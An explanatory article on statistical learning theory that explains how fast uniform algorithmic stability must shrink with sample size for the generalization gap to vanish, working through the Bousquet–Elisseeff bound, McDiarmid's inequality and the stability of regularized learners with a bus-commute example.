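# How fast algorithmic stability must improve with sample size for the generalization gap to vanish

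## What are algorithmic stability and the generalization gap?

A learning algorithm turns a set of training examples into a model that makes predictions. The algorithm is stable if changing one of its m training examples barely changes the model's losses. The generalization gap is the difference between the model's average loss on new data and its average loss on the training examples. Stability keeps this gap small, and learning theorists have long asked how quickly the sensitivity to one example must shrink, as m grows, for the gap to vanish. The best-known theorem, from Bousquet and Elisseeff's *Stability and Generalization* (2002), gives a vanishing bound only if the sensitivity shrinks faster than 1/√m. Work between 2018 and 2026 established that any sensitivity tending to zero is enough.

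### The sample, the loss and the gap

Suppose a commuter wants to use a record of m past bus rides to predict how long a ride will take. Each entry zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) holds the departure time and weather (the input xᵢ) and the duration in hours (the label yᵢ). No ride lasts longer than an hour. The m entries form the training sample S. A learning algorithm A maps S to a model A_S, which predicts the duration for any departure time and weather. The loss ℓ(A_S, z) measures the model's error on an example z. Here it is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual durations, so it lies between 0 and an upper limit M = 1.

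The theory assumes that all rides, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed, unknown probability distribution. Real bus rides fit this assumption only roughly, because roadworks can slow down a whole month of them.

- Risk: R = the average of ℓ(A_S, z) over a new example z.
- Empirical risk: R_emp = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(A_S, zᵢ), the average over the training sample.
- Generalization gap: R − R_emp.

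The generalization gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. The commuter can compute the empirical risk from the record, but not the risk. The gap is random because a different set of m rides would have given a different model and a different empirical risk. A model with a small gap can still be bad. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that a model that always outputs 0 generalizes perfectly well but is nearly always useless.

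The gap can also be as large as the risk. In *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, Devroye and Wagner (1979) considered a classifier in which every training point within distance r of a new point votes for its own label. If r is smaller than the distance between any two training points, each training point receives only its own vote. The training error is then zero, however large the risk is.

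### Uniform stability

Take two samples S and S′ of size m that differ in a single example. Train on both, and compare the losses of the two models at some point z. The uniform stability β of the algorithm is the largest difference that can arise:

β = max |ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S′, z)|, over all such pairs S, S′ and all points z.

Strictly, β is a supremum, the least upper bound. The point z need not belong to either sample. The definition does not involve probability, so β covers even the worst possible record of rides, however unlikely. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) uses this definition, with γ in place of β, and *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) works with the same quantity.

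Suppose the commuter ignores departure time and weather and always predicts the mean of the m recorded durations, ȳ = (y₁ + … + y_m)/m. If one duration yᵢ is replaced by another value yᵢ′ in [0, 1], the sum changes by |yᵢ′ − yᵢ|, which is at most 1, so the mean changes by at most 1/m. The loss at a ride of duration y is |ȳ − y|, which changes by no more than ȳ does, so β ≤ 1/m. In fact β = 1/m, because if all recorded durations are 0 and one of them becomes 1, the loss at y = 0 rises from 0 to 1/m. With 250 rides on record, changing one entry can shift the loss by at most 1/250 of an hour, about 14 seconds.

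If the algorithm predicts the longest recorded ride instead of the mean, β = 1 however long the record is, because changing one entry in a record of zeros to 1 moves the prediction from 0 to 1.

In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff defined β by removing an example instead of replacing it, comparing the model trained on all m examples with the model trained on the remaining m − 1. Removing the i-th entry from S, or from the sample with zᵢ replaced, leaves the same m − 1 examples. The models trained on the two full samples each have losses within β of the model trained on those m − 1 examples, so their losses are within 2β of each other. Removal stability β therefore implies replacement stability 2β, and the factor of two affects only the constants, not how fast β shrinks. For the mean predictor the factor is unnecessary, since removing an entry also moves the mean by at most 1/m. The converse fails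 in general. An algorithm that outputs the constant 0 for even m and the constant 1 for odd m has replacement stability 0, yet removing one example switches its output between 0 and 1. From here on, β refers to replacement stability.

### What a rate is

Since β depends on the sample size m, it is useful to describe a learner by how β changes as m grows. A quantity is of order 1/m, written O(1/m), if it is at most some constant times 1/m for all large m, so both 1/m and 50/m qualify. It falls faster than 1/√m, written o(1/√m), if its product with √m tends to zero as m grows.

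| β | at m = 10,000 | at m = 1,000,000 | β·√m at the two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/m | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01, then 0.001 |
| m^(−3/4) | 0.001 | about 0.00003 | 0.1, then about 0.03 |
| 1/√m | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1, then 1 |

If β decreases as 1/m, a hundred times more data cuts it by a factor of 100. The factor is about 32 at the rate m^(−3/4) and only 10 at the rate 1/√m, though β tends to zero in all three cases. Bousquet and Elisseeff called an algorithm "stable" only if its β decreases as 1/m. Most later authors use the word less strictly.

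### Three senses in which the gap can vanish

The average gap is at most β, which can be proved by swapping two examples. Let z′ be an extra example drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample. The average risk is the average loss of A_S at z′, which is outside the sample. Because zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, we can swap them without changing the average, so the average training loss at zᵢ equals the average loss at z′ of the model trained on S with zᵢ replaced by z′. The average gap is therefore an average of differences between the losses at z′ of two models whose samples differ in one example, and each difference is at most β. Hardt and Recht give this as an exact identity between the expected gap and an averaged form of stability, with the bound by β as a corollary. For the commuter's mean predictor, the average gap is at most 1/m.

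So the average gap over all possible training samples vanishes whenever β tends to zero, at any speed. But the commuter has only one sample, and the gap on it can be large even when the average is zero, because positive and negative gaps cancel. Suppose each bus is late or on time by the toss of a fair coin, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A learner stores the exact departure time of every recorded ride, no two alike. If the record contains an even number of late rides, its model returns the recorded answer at each stored time. If the number is odd, it returns the opposite answer. At all other times it predicts "on time". The model is wrong half the time on new rides, so the risk is always 1/2. The empirical risk is 0 on half of all samples and 1 on the other half. The gap is therefore +1/2 or −1/2 with equal chance, so it averages zero even though its size is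 1/2 on every sample.

This cancellation matters for proofs, even though nobody would build such a learner. The standard tool for passing from an average to a single sample is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can exceed many times its mean. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, note that the gap can be negative, so an average gap of at most β does not give even the weak guarantee that the gap stays below a constant times β/δ on all but a fraction δ of samples.

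A stronger requirement is that the gap vanish *in probability*: for every fixed ε > 0, the chance that its size exceeds ε tends to zero as m grows. Because the gap always lies between −M and M, it then also vanishes on average. This requirement doesn't specify how quickly samples with a large gap become rare. Devroye and Wagner gave an example in which bad samples become rare slowly. It uses the leave-one-out estimate of the error, computed by setting aside each example in turn, training on the others and testing on the one set aside. The labels are again fair coin tosses, and the learner predicts whichever label is in the majority, so the true error is 1/2. If an even-sized sample splits exactly in half, setting aside any example puts its label in the minority, so all m tests fail and the estimate is 1. The probability of an exact split is of order 1/√m, about 8% at m = 100 and 0.8% at m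 = 10,000. The estimate is right on average and converges in probability to the true error, but it is off by 1/2 more often than most users would accept.

The gap vanishes *with high probability* if it has a bound that holds on all but a fraction δ of samples, grows only with log(1/δ) as δ shrinks, and tends to zero as m grows with δ fixed. Reducing the failure probability δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises log(1/δ) from 4.6 to 13.8, but raises 1/δ from a hundred to a million. Feldman and Vondrák explain that this matters in practice because people train a model under many settings and keep the one with the lowest empirical error, so the bound has to hold for all the candidates at once. With 1,000 candidates, one divides δ by 1,000, which adds about 7 to log(1/δ) but multiplies 1/δ by 1,000.

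An algorithm with a small average error can still do badly on some training samples. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) studies a classification method whose average error is close to the best possible. In the simplest case it treats, the average error is at most 1/(m+1). The paper shows how to choose the method's free details so that at least one training sample in 2m + 1 gives predictions that are wrong half the time. The method makes no mistakes on its training points, so this error is also its generalization gap. At m = 1,000, the average error is below 0.1%, but roughly one training sample in 2,000 gives a model no better than a coin flip. The best general bound one can prove for this method grows like 1/δ.

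### The gap of a model fixed in advance

Perfect stability does not bring the gap to zero. Suppose the commuter ignores the record and trusts the printed timetable. The timetable is a model fixed in advance: no change to the sample alters it, so β = 0. Its average loss on the 250 recorded rides still differs from its average loss on all rides, for the same reason that a poll of 250 voters misses the true vote share. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the miss:

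P(R − R_emp ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²/M²).

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε, we find that the gap is at most M·√(log(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability 1 − δ. For 250 rides and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.077 hours, or a little under five minutes, compared with 14 seconds for the mean predictor's β.

This sampling error, of order M/√m, is unavoidable in general. If the loss of a fixed model is 0 or M with equal probability, the gap has mean zero and a standard deviation of exactly M/(2√m). Feldman and Vondrák conclude that any general bound for stable algorithms must contain a term of this size, and the bound in *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) still has one. The gap can be smaller in special cases. Hardt and Recht show that when a fixed classifier makes no mistakes on the sample, its gap is at most log(1/δ)/m with probability 1 − δ. Outside such cases, stability can at best reduce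 a learner's gap to about that of a model fixed before the sample is drawn.

### Early history

The idea of algorithmic stability predates the term. Bousquet and colleagues trace its first use to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, but Hardt and Recht think the argument is probably a decade older. Hardt and Recht describe it for the perceptron, an early algorithm that looks for a flat boundary between two classes and adjusts it after each mistake. The perceptron trains on all but one of m + 1 examples that such a boundary can separate. If it would never have made an adjustment on the omitted example when training on all m + 1, leaving that example out changes nothing, and the model classifies it correctly. The average error is therefore at most the expected number of adjustments divided by m + 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* derives the analogous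 bound for the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, using the number of support vectors, the examples that fix the boundary, instead of the number of adjustments.

These were bounds on averages, and researchers questioned early on whether averages were enough. Aden-Ali and colleagues recount that Lunts and Brailovsky noticed in 1967 that leave-one-out arguments need not control the error on individual samples, and tied the variance to the stability of the algorithm. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in their 1974 book whether, for most classifiers of practical interest, a small leave-one-out error also means a small true error with high probability. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied rules that look only at the k nearest training points. They bounded the mean-square difference between the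 true error and the leave-one-out estimate by a constant divided by m, using the average change caused by removing one example, which later authors named hypothesis stability. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, proved for the same rules that the chance of a difference larger than any fixed ε falls exponentially in m. Each of these results covered one family of rules, and there was no high-probability bound for every uniformly stable algorithm until 2002.

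## Why was stability thought to have to fall faster than 1/√m?

The threshold comes from the 2002 theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff. For replacement stability β, the theorem takes the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

R − R_emp ≤ β + (2mβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

Dividing 2mβ by √(2m) leaves β·√(2m), so the bound tends to zero only if β falls faster than 1/√m. Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2012) prove this version of the bound in *Foundations of Machine Learning*. They show that the gap is small on average and that replacing one example changes it only slightly. McDiarmid's inequality then bounds the probability that the gap is far from its average.

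### The average gap is at most β

The first step is the swapping argument given earlier. If Sᵢ is the sample S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′, the argument gives the identity

E[R − R_emp] = (1/m) · Σ E[ℓ(A_S, z′) − ℓ(A_Sᵢ, z′)].

Each difference is at most β, so the average gap is too. Bousquet and Elisseeff assumed that the algorithm ignores the order of its examples, which makes all m terms equal, so they needed to write only one. Averaging over i makes this assumption unnecessary.

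If the loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual duration, one can check the result by hand for the commuter's mean predictor. Let σ² be the variance of the durations. The average risk is σ²(1 + 1/m) and the average empirical risk is σ²(1 − 1/m), so the average gap is 2σ²/m. Durations between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the average gap is at most 1/(2m). For this loss β is just under 2/m, so the bound on the average gap is about four times too large at the largest possible variance, but it shrinks at the right rate, 1/m.

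### Replacing one example moves the gap by at most 2β + M/m

To see how much the gap can change, we replace zᵢ with another example zᵢ′ and retrain. The loss on each new example moves by at most β, so the risk, which is the average of these losses, also moves by at most β.

The empirical risk is the mean of m training losses. The loss at each of the m − 1 unchanged examples moves by at most β. The remaining loss goes from that of the old model at zᵢ to that of the new model at zᵢ′. Since the model and the example both change, stability does not limit this difference, but both losses lie between 0 and M. The difference is therefore at most M, and it counts for M/m in the mean. Altogether the gap moves by at most

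β + (m − 1)β/m + M/m ≤ 2β + M/m.

With 250 rides on record, this comes to 3/250 of an hour, or about 43 seconds, for the mean predictor under the absolute loss. Two-thirds of it comes from retraining. The other third, M/m, comes from a different ride entering the average, so it would be there even for the printed timetable. *Generalization Bounds and Stability*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Rosasco and Poggio (2009), uses 2M/m for this part, which doubles the sampling error in the final bound but does not affect any of the rates.

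### McDiarmid's inequality

The gap can still be large even if its average is small and each replacement changes it only slightly. Turning one training sample into an entirely different one can take m replacements, each changing the gap by up to 2β + M/m, so the total change could exceed M. The proof therefore has to show why so many changes rarely push the gap in the same direction.

Colin McDiarmid supplied one in 1989. Devroye (1991) presented the result as an extension of Hoeffding's inequality to complicated functions of independent variables that are "relatively robust to individual changes". Let F be a function of m independent variables, and suppose that changing the i-th variable alone never moves F by more than cᵢ. Then F rarely exceeds its average by much more than the square root of the sum of the cᵢ²:

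P(F − E[F] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² / (c₁² + … + c_m²)).

Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, gives a short proof that reveals the variables one at a time. After each one, compute the expected value of F given what is known so far. This running forecast starts at E[F], before anything is known, and ends at F itself. The i-th revelation moves the forecast by a random amount, which averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. For a step like this, a lemma of Hoeffding's shows that the average of exp(λ · step) is at most exp(λ²cᵢ²/8), for any λ > 0. Multiplying these factors over all m steps gives

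E[exp(λ(F − E[F]))] ≤ exp(λ²(c₁² + … + c_m²)/8).

The exponential is positive, so Markov's inequality applies to it. Choosing the λ that makes the resulting bound smallest gives McDiarmid's inequality.

Upward and downward steps partly cancel, as in a random walk. If every cᵢ equals the same c, the inequality implies that F is within a few multiples of c·√m of its average with high probability, although m steps in the same direction could move it by as much as c·m. Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which F is the average of m losses between 0 and M, so c = M/m.

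For the generalization gap, c = 2β + M/m. The sum of the squares is m(2β + M/m)², or (2mβ + M)²/m, and so

P(gap − average gap ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2mε² / (2mβ + M)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = (2mβ + M)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). Adding the average gap, which is at most β, completes the proof.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's original bound has larger constants:

R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4mβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

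Here β stands for removal stability, which implies replacement stability 2β, so substituting 2β for β in the replacement version gives this formula. They also proved a nearly identical bound with the leave-one-out error in place of the training error. Because the two bounds are so similar, they concluded that their method suits algorithms whose training error is close to their leave-one-out error, but not algorithms that simply minimize the training error.

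The theorem does not help directly with classifiers if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Removing an example either leaves such a loss unchanged or changes it by 1, so β is 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the training data never affect the loss. For classifiers that predict the sign of a real-valued score, Bousquet and Elisseeff replaced the jump with a ramp. The ramp loss is 1 when the sign is wrong and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves a chosen margin onto the correct side of zero. If removing an example changes the score by at most s, the ramp loss changes by at most s divided by the margin. The ramp loss is never smaller than the original loss, so a bound on the risk under the ramp also bounds the true error rate.

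### Two thresholds in the bound

Multiplying out the bracket in the replacement version gives

gap ≤ β + β·√(2m ln(1/δ)) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The standalone β term bounds the average gap. The term with M is the sampling error, and when β = 0 the formula reduces to Hoeffding's bound for a model fixed in advance. The middle term accounts for the model's dependence on the data. At a fixed δ, it is larger than the bound on the average gap by a factor of order √m.

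*Algorithmic Stability I*, a later paper, separates these effects exactly. It starts with the loss at each point z averaged over all possible training samples. This averaged loss does not depend on the sample drawn, so its gap is pure sampling error. The middle term has to cover the rest of the gap, which comes from the difference between the trained model's loss and the averaged loss.

Let β = m^(−a). Ignoring constants, the three terms are then m^(−a), m^(1/2 − a) and the sampling error, m^(−1/2). The middle term tends to zero only if a is greater than 1/2. If a is between 1/2 and 1, the bound vanishes at the rate m^(1/2 − a), which is slower than 1/√m. If a is at least 1, the middle term falls at least as fast as the sampling error, so the bound vanishes at the rate 1/√m, and greater stability does not improve this rate.

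The table gives the bound for M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| β | Bound at m = 10,000 | Bound at m = 1,000,000 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model fixed in advance) | 0.012 | 0.0012 | 1/√m |
| 1/m | 0.037 | 0.0037 | 1/√m |
| m^(−3/4) | 0.26 | 0.079 | m^(−1/4) |
| 1/√m | 2.47 | 2.45 | does not vanish |

At β = 1/m, the bound is about three times the sampling error at both sample sizes. At β = m^(−3/4), a hundred times more data reduces the bound only by a factor of about three. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 1,400 examples if β = 1/m, but about 390,000 if β = m^(−3/4).

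When β = 1/√m, the bound approaches √(2 ln(1/δ)) as m grows. The gap between losses in [0, 1] can never exceed 1, so the bound is useless unless one accepts a failure probability δ above 60%. If β = 0.1/√m and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.24, which is informative, but more data will not bring the bound below that value.

Even above both thresholds, the bound can be loose for small samples. For the commuter's mean predictor, with 250 rides and β = 1/250, the bound is 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes, of which sampling error accounts for less than five.

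### How researchers read the thresholds

Bousquet and Elisseeff called an algorithm stable when β decreases as 1/m, and remarked that the theorem gives "tight bounds" in that case. The bounds are tight in rate because no general bound can fall faster than the sampling error, and the theorem's bound matches that error up to a constant when β is of order 1/m. Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that they needed β = O(1/m) for interesting results. That is stricter than the theorem requires, since the bound also vanishes, though more slowly, when β decreases as m^(−3/4).

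Both thresholds appear in teaching materials. Rosasco and Poggio told their students that a β of k/m, for some constant k, is "good enough", since convergence is still at 1/√m even when β = 0. They added that stability of this order seems a strong requirement. *Foundations of Machine Learning* gives β = o(1/√m) as a necessary condition for the bounds in its stability chapter to converge. The chapter does not make this a necessary condition for generalization, and its notes point out that some algorithms may generalize well without being uniformly stable at all.

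The case where β is of order 1/√m matters because some standard learners reach their best guaranteed risk only at that rate. It is easy to construct algorithms for which the average size of the generalization gap is at least of order β + 1/√m. This lower bound matches the 2002 theorem's upper bound at β = 1/m. At β = 1/√m, however, the lower bound is of order 1/√m, while the theorem's bound stays constant as m grows. Feldman and Vondrák wrote in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) that they knew of no earlier result that narrowed this difference for high-probability bounds, although other researchers had conjectured that better bounds existed.

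### The gap can vanish when the bound does not

An upper bound that stays large is compatible with a gap that shrinks to nothing. Suppose again that each bus is late (y = 1) or on time (y = 0) by the toss of a fair coin, and that the loss is |c − y| for a prediction c between 0 and 1. Let s be the fraction of late buses in the record. A learner exaggerates any departure from one half and predicts

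c = 1/2 + √m · (s − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1. Changing one entry moves s by at most 1/m and c by at most 1/√m, so β = 1/√m. The prediction never settles down. Before the cut-off its standard deviation is 1/2, however long the record is.

The risk is nevertheless 1/2 for every c, because a bus is equally likely to be late or on time. The empirical risk is s(1 − c) + (1 − s)c, and subtracting it from 1/2 gives a gap of

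(s − 1/2)(2c − 1).

Since 2c − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the size of the gap is at most |s − 1/2|, the error of an ordinary poll. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap is below 0.014 with 95% probability at m = 10,000, and below 0.0014 at m = 1,000,000. The theorem's bounds on the gap for the same β are 2.47 and 2.45.

One learner on one kind of data cannot settle the general case, but Bousquet and Elisseeff's paper contains a second bound that goes a long way towards doing so. Extending an argument of Devroye and Wagner's, they limited the average *squared* gap. In terms of replacement stability, their result implies

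E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ M²/(2m) + 3Mβ.

The bound on the average squared gap, M²/(2m) + 3Mβ, tends to zero as m grows whenever β does, however slowly. Because the gap is squared, positive and negative gaps don't cancel in the average, so Chebyshev's inequality can be used to bound the gap on individual samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the size of the gap is at most √((M²/(2m) + 3Mβ)/δ). The gap therefore vanishes in probability for every uniformly stable algorithm whose β tends to zero, and this was already provable in 2002. At β = 1/√m, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.78 for 10,000 examples and 0.245 for a million.

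This result did not replace the theorem because its bound grows too quickly as the failure probability δ shrinks. With a million examples, β = 1/m and δ of one in a million, the high-probability theorem limits the gap to 0.008, while the squared-gap argument gives a limit of 1.87, which is too large to be useful. It was still unknown whether a bound could both vanish and grow only with log(1/δ) when β does not fall faster than 1/√m.

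The requirement came from McDiarmid's inequality. The bound on the average gap, β, and the bound on the effect of one replacement, 2β + M/m, both tend to zero whenever β does. The factor √m enters only when the inequality combines the effects of m replacements. The inequality itself can't be sharpened in general. If F is c times the number of heads in m fair coin tosses, each toss can change F by exactly c, and the standard deviation of F is c·√m/2. With c = 2/√m, the effect of each toss tends to zero as m grows, but the standard deviation of F stays at 1.

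A better bound for stable algorithms must therefore use some property of the generalization gap besides how far one example can move it. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, credit Feldman and Vondrák with showing that the extra √m is "not intrinsic to uniform stability". Bousquet and Elisseeff had already called some of their own estimates "quite crude" in their closing discussion. They thought a refinement should be possible and left it as an open problem.

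## How stable are regularized learners, and where does the best tuning put them?

Many standard learners choose the model that minimizes the average training loss plus a complexity penalty weighted by λ, the regularization strength. For penalties based on a squared norm, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 that β is at most a constant times 1/(λm). If λ stays fixed as the sample grows, β is of order 1/m and their theorem gives its best rate. But a fixed λ can keep the model from reaching the best fit no matter how much data there is, and the λ with the best guaranteed risk shrinks as 1/√m. With that λ, β is of order 1/√m, and the theorem's bound no longer vanishes.

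### How the penalty limits the effect of one example

A linear model has a vector of weights w and predicts w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The learner minimizes

F(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The proof needs the loss to be a convex function of the prediction, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. It also needs a limit σ on the steepness of the loss: changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most σ times as much. For the absolute loss, σ = 1. Finally, no input vector may be longer than κ, so moving the weights by a distance d changes any prediction by at most κd.

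Let w minimize F, and let v minimize G, which is F without the term for zᵢ. Let d be the distance between w and v. Because of the penalty, F curves upwards at least as strongly as λ‖w‖² does, so moving a distance d away from its minimizer raises F by at least λd². The same is true of G:

F(v) − F(w) ≥ λd² and G(w) − G(v) ≥ λd².

F and G differ only by ℓ(·, zᵢ)/m. If we add the two inequalities, everything else cancels:

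2λd² ≤ (ℓ(v, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ))/m ≤ σκd/m.

Therefore d is at most σκ/(2λm). Replacing an example amounts to removing the old one and adding the new one, so it moves the weights by at most twice this distance, σκ/(λm). Predictions then move by at most κ times that, and losses by at most σ times as much again:

β ≤ σ²κ²/(λm).

The factor 1/m is the weight of one example in the average. The factor 1/λ appears because a smaller λ makes the objective flatter, so changing one example can move its minimizer further.

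Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, σ²κ²/(2λm), is half the one derived here because they measure stability by removing a training example instead of replacing one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, do replace an example, but their bound, 2σ²κ²/(λm), is twice the one derived here because they use the curvature around only one of the two minimizers.

The same proof covers kernel methods, which replace x with a possibly infinite list of features computed from it and fit a linear model to those features. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the inner product of two such lists without computing the lists themselves. The proof requires only that k(x, x), the squared length of a feature list, never exceeds κ². For the widely used Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1 for every x, so κ = 1.

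If the commuter fits such a model to 250 rides under the absolute loss with λ = 0.1, changing one ride can shift the loss by at most 1/(0.1 · 250) = 0.04 hours, or 2.4 minutes. The figure for the mean predictor was 14 seconds.

### Constants for four learners

Bousquet and Elisseeff worked out the constants for several learners in use at the time. The table doubles these constants to convert them to replacement stability.

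| Learner | Loss | β is at most | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | absolute error beyond a tolerance | κ²/(λm) | k(x, x) ≤ κ², no bias term |
| Soft-margin support vector classification | ramp loss with margin 1 | κ²/(λm) | k(x, x) ≤ κ², no bias term |
| Ridge regression | squared error | 4κ²B²/(λm) | k(x, x) ≤ κ², targets and predictions between 0 and B |
| Relative-entropy regularization | weighted average loss of the base models | 2M²/(λm) | losses of the base models between 0 and M |

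**Support vector regression** ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance and counts only the excess of larger ones, so σ = 1. The 2002 theorem also requires an upper limit M on the loss, which here depends on λ. If the targets lie between 0 and B, the model with all weights zero has an average loss of at most B and no penalty. The minimizer's objective is therefore also at most B, so λ‖w‖² ≤ B. Predictions are then at most κ√(B/λ) in magnitude, and the loss is at most B + κ√(B/λ). The sampling-error term in the bound therefore grows to order 1/√(λm) as λ shrinks.

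**Soft-margin support vector classification** trains on the hinge loss. With labels y = ±1 and a real-valued score, this loss is 1 − y · score when that is positive and 0 otherwise. No single upper bound on the hinge loss holds for every λ, so Bousquet and Elisseeff evaluated the trained classifier with the ramp loss, which at margin 1 is the hinge loss capped at 1. Replacing one training example changes the score by at most κ²/(λm), so the ramp loss also changes by at most that amount, and its upper bound is M = 1 for every λ. The ramp loss never exceeds the hinge loss, so the average hinge loss on the training sample can replace the empirical risk in the bound.

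**Ridge regression** uses the squared error, which gets steeper as the prediction moves away from the target. The constant in the table takes σ = 2B, which is correct if predictions stay between 0 and B, but the method does not keep them there. Suppose there is a single input x between 0 and 1 and the targets also lie between 0 and 1, so that κ = B = 1. The ridge solution is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λm).

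Let λ = 0.01, and let the sample consist of 10,000 copies of the example x = 0.1, y = 1. Then w = 5, so the model predicts 5 at x = 1. Replacing one copy with the example x = 1, y = 0 lowers w to about 4.975 and the squared error at the new example from 25 to about 24.75. This change of 0.25 exceeds the maximum of 0.04 given by the formula in the table.

A lemma in Bousquet and Elisseeff's paper gives a safe value of σ, which grows as 1/√λ. With that value, β is at most of order 1/(λ²m), and samples like this one show that β can be that large. At a fixed λ, this is still of order 1/m. The average gap scales better with λ than the worst case does. For smooth nonnegative losses such as the squared error, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound the average gap by a constant times 1/(λm), provided that λ is not too small compared with 1/m.

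**Relative-entropy regularization** blends existing models. Suppose the commuter has forecasts from several apps and gives them weights that add up to 1. The loss is the weighted average of the apps' losses. The learner minimizes the empirical risk plus λ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the weights have moved from fixed prior weights. The solution multiplies each prior weight by exp(−(empirical risk of that app)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Replacing one ride changes each app's empirical risk by at most M/m, and hence each exponent by at most M/(λm).

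The general proof still works if we measure distance by the total absolute change in the weights. The relative entropy of one set of weights to another is at least half the square of this distance, which provides the curvature the proof needs. The distance is then at most 2M/(λm), and multiplying by M gives the constant in the table.

### What happens without curvature

Support vector machines usually add a constant b, the bias term, to the score and leave it out of the penalty. Bousquet and Elisseeff analyzed the version without b and left open whether the analysis could include it. In the worst case it can't. Suppose that all 251 rides on record have the same departure time and weather, and that the tolerance is zero. Then b alone can fit the durations as well as b and w together, so the penalty drives w to zero and b becomes the median duration. If 126 durations are 0 and 125 are 1, the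 median is 0, but changing one of the zeros to 1 raises the median to 1. So β = 1, and neither a larger sample nor a larger λ reduces it. Including b in the penalty, as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, restores the result with κ² + 1 in place of κ².

Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, asked how much curvature a penalty P needs. They compared its values at two minimizers a and b, trained on samples that differ in one example, with its value at the midpoint between them. If

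P(a) + P(b) − 2P((a + b)/2) ≥ C · ‖a − b‖^ξ

for some C > 0 and ξ > 1, then β is at most a constant times (1/(λm))^(1/(ξ − 1)). A squared norm has ξ = 2, which gives 1/(λm) again. At a fixed λ, the 2002 bound vanishes only if ξ is below 3. The penalty ‖w‖⁴ is too flat near zero: it has ξ = 4, and the resulting β falls only as m^(−1/3).

The same result covers the elastic net, whose penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to a small multiple of their squares. All the guaranteed curvature comes from the squares, so halving that multiple doubles the bound on β. For the penalty Σ|wⱼ|^p with p between 1 and 2, β is of order 1/m at a fixed λ but grows as λ^(−2/p) when λ shrinks, and the constant becomes infinite as p approaches 1. At p = 1 the penalty has no curvature, and sparse methods that rely on it alone are not uniformly stable.

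### The price of a fixed λ

Bousquet and Elisseeff pointed out that a stable learner, one with small β, must accept some extra training errors rather than simply minimize the training error. If λ is fixed, these extra errors persist as the sample grows.

Suppose each bus is late (y = 1) with probability p and otherwise on time (y = 0). The model predicts a number c = 1/2 + u between 0 and 1, its loss is |c − y|, and the penalty is λu². If s is the fraction of late buses in the record, the average training loss is 1/2 − (2s − 1)u, and the minimizer of the whole objective is

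u = (s − 1/2)/λ,

cut off at −1/2 and 1/2. Changing one entry near s = 1/2 moves s by 1/m and u by 1/(λm), so β = 1/(λm). Here σ = κ = 1, so the general bound holds with equality.

Let p = 0.6 and λ = 0.4. As the record grows, s settles at 0.6, u at 0.25 and the prediction at 0.75. The risk settles at 0.45, but always predicting "late" has a risk of 0.40. The excess risk, meaning the learned model's risk minus the lowest risk attainable in the class, therefore stays at about 0.05 as m grows. Meanwhile, β = 2.5/m falls at the rate that Bousquet and Elisseeff required of a stable algorithm. For any fixed λ up to 2, the excess risk settles at λ/8 when p = 1/2 + λ/4.

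Some data are easier. If p = 0.9 and λ is still 0.4, the formula for u gives a value near 1, which the cut-off reduces to 1/2. The model then predicts "late" with full confidence, and the penalty does no harm. But a learner that must do well for every p needs a λ that tends to zero.

### The tuning with the best guarantee

To see how fast λ should shrink, consider convex 1-Lipschitz losses, which change by at most the distance the weights move, and confine the weights to the unit ball, ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The stability proof still works under this constraint and gives β ≤ 1/(λm), so the average gap is also at most 1/(λm).

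Now let w* be the model with the lowest risk in the ball. Because the learned model minimizes the objective, its empirical risk is at most that of w* plus λ‖w*‖², and ‖w*‖² is at most 1. The model w* doesn't depend on the sample, so its empirical risk equals its risk on average. Putting these together,

average excess risk ≤ λ + 1/(λm).

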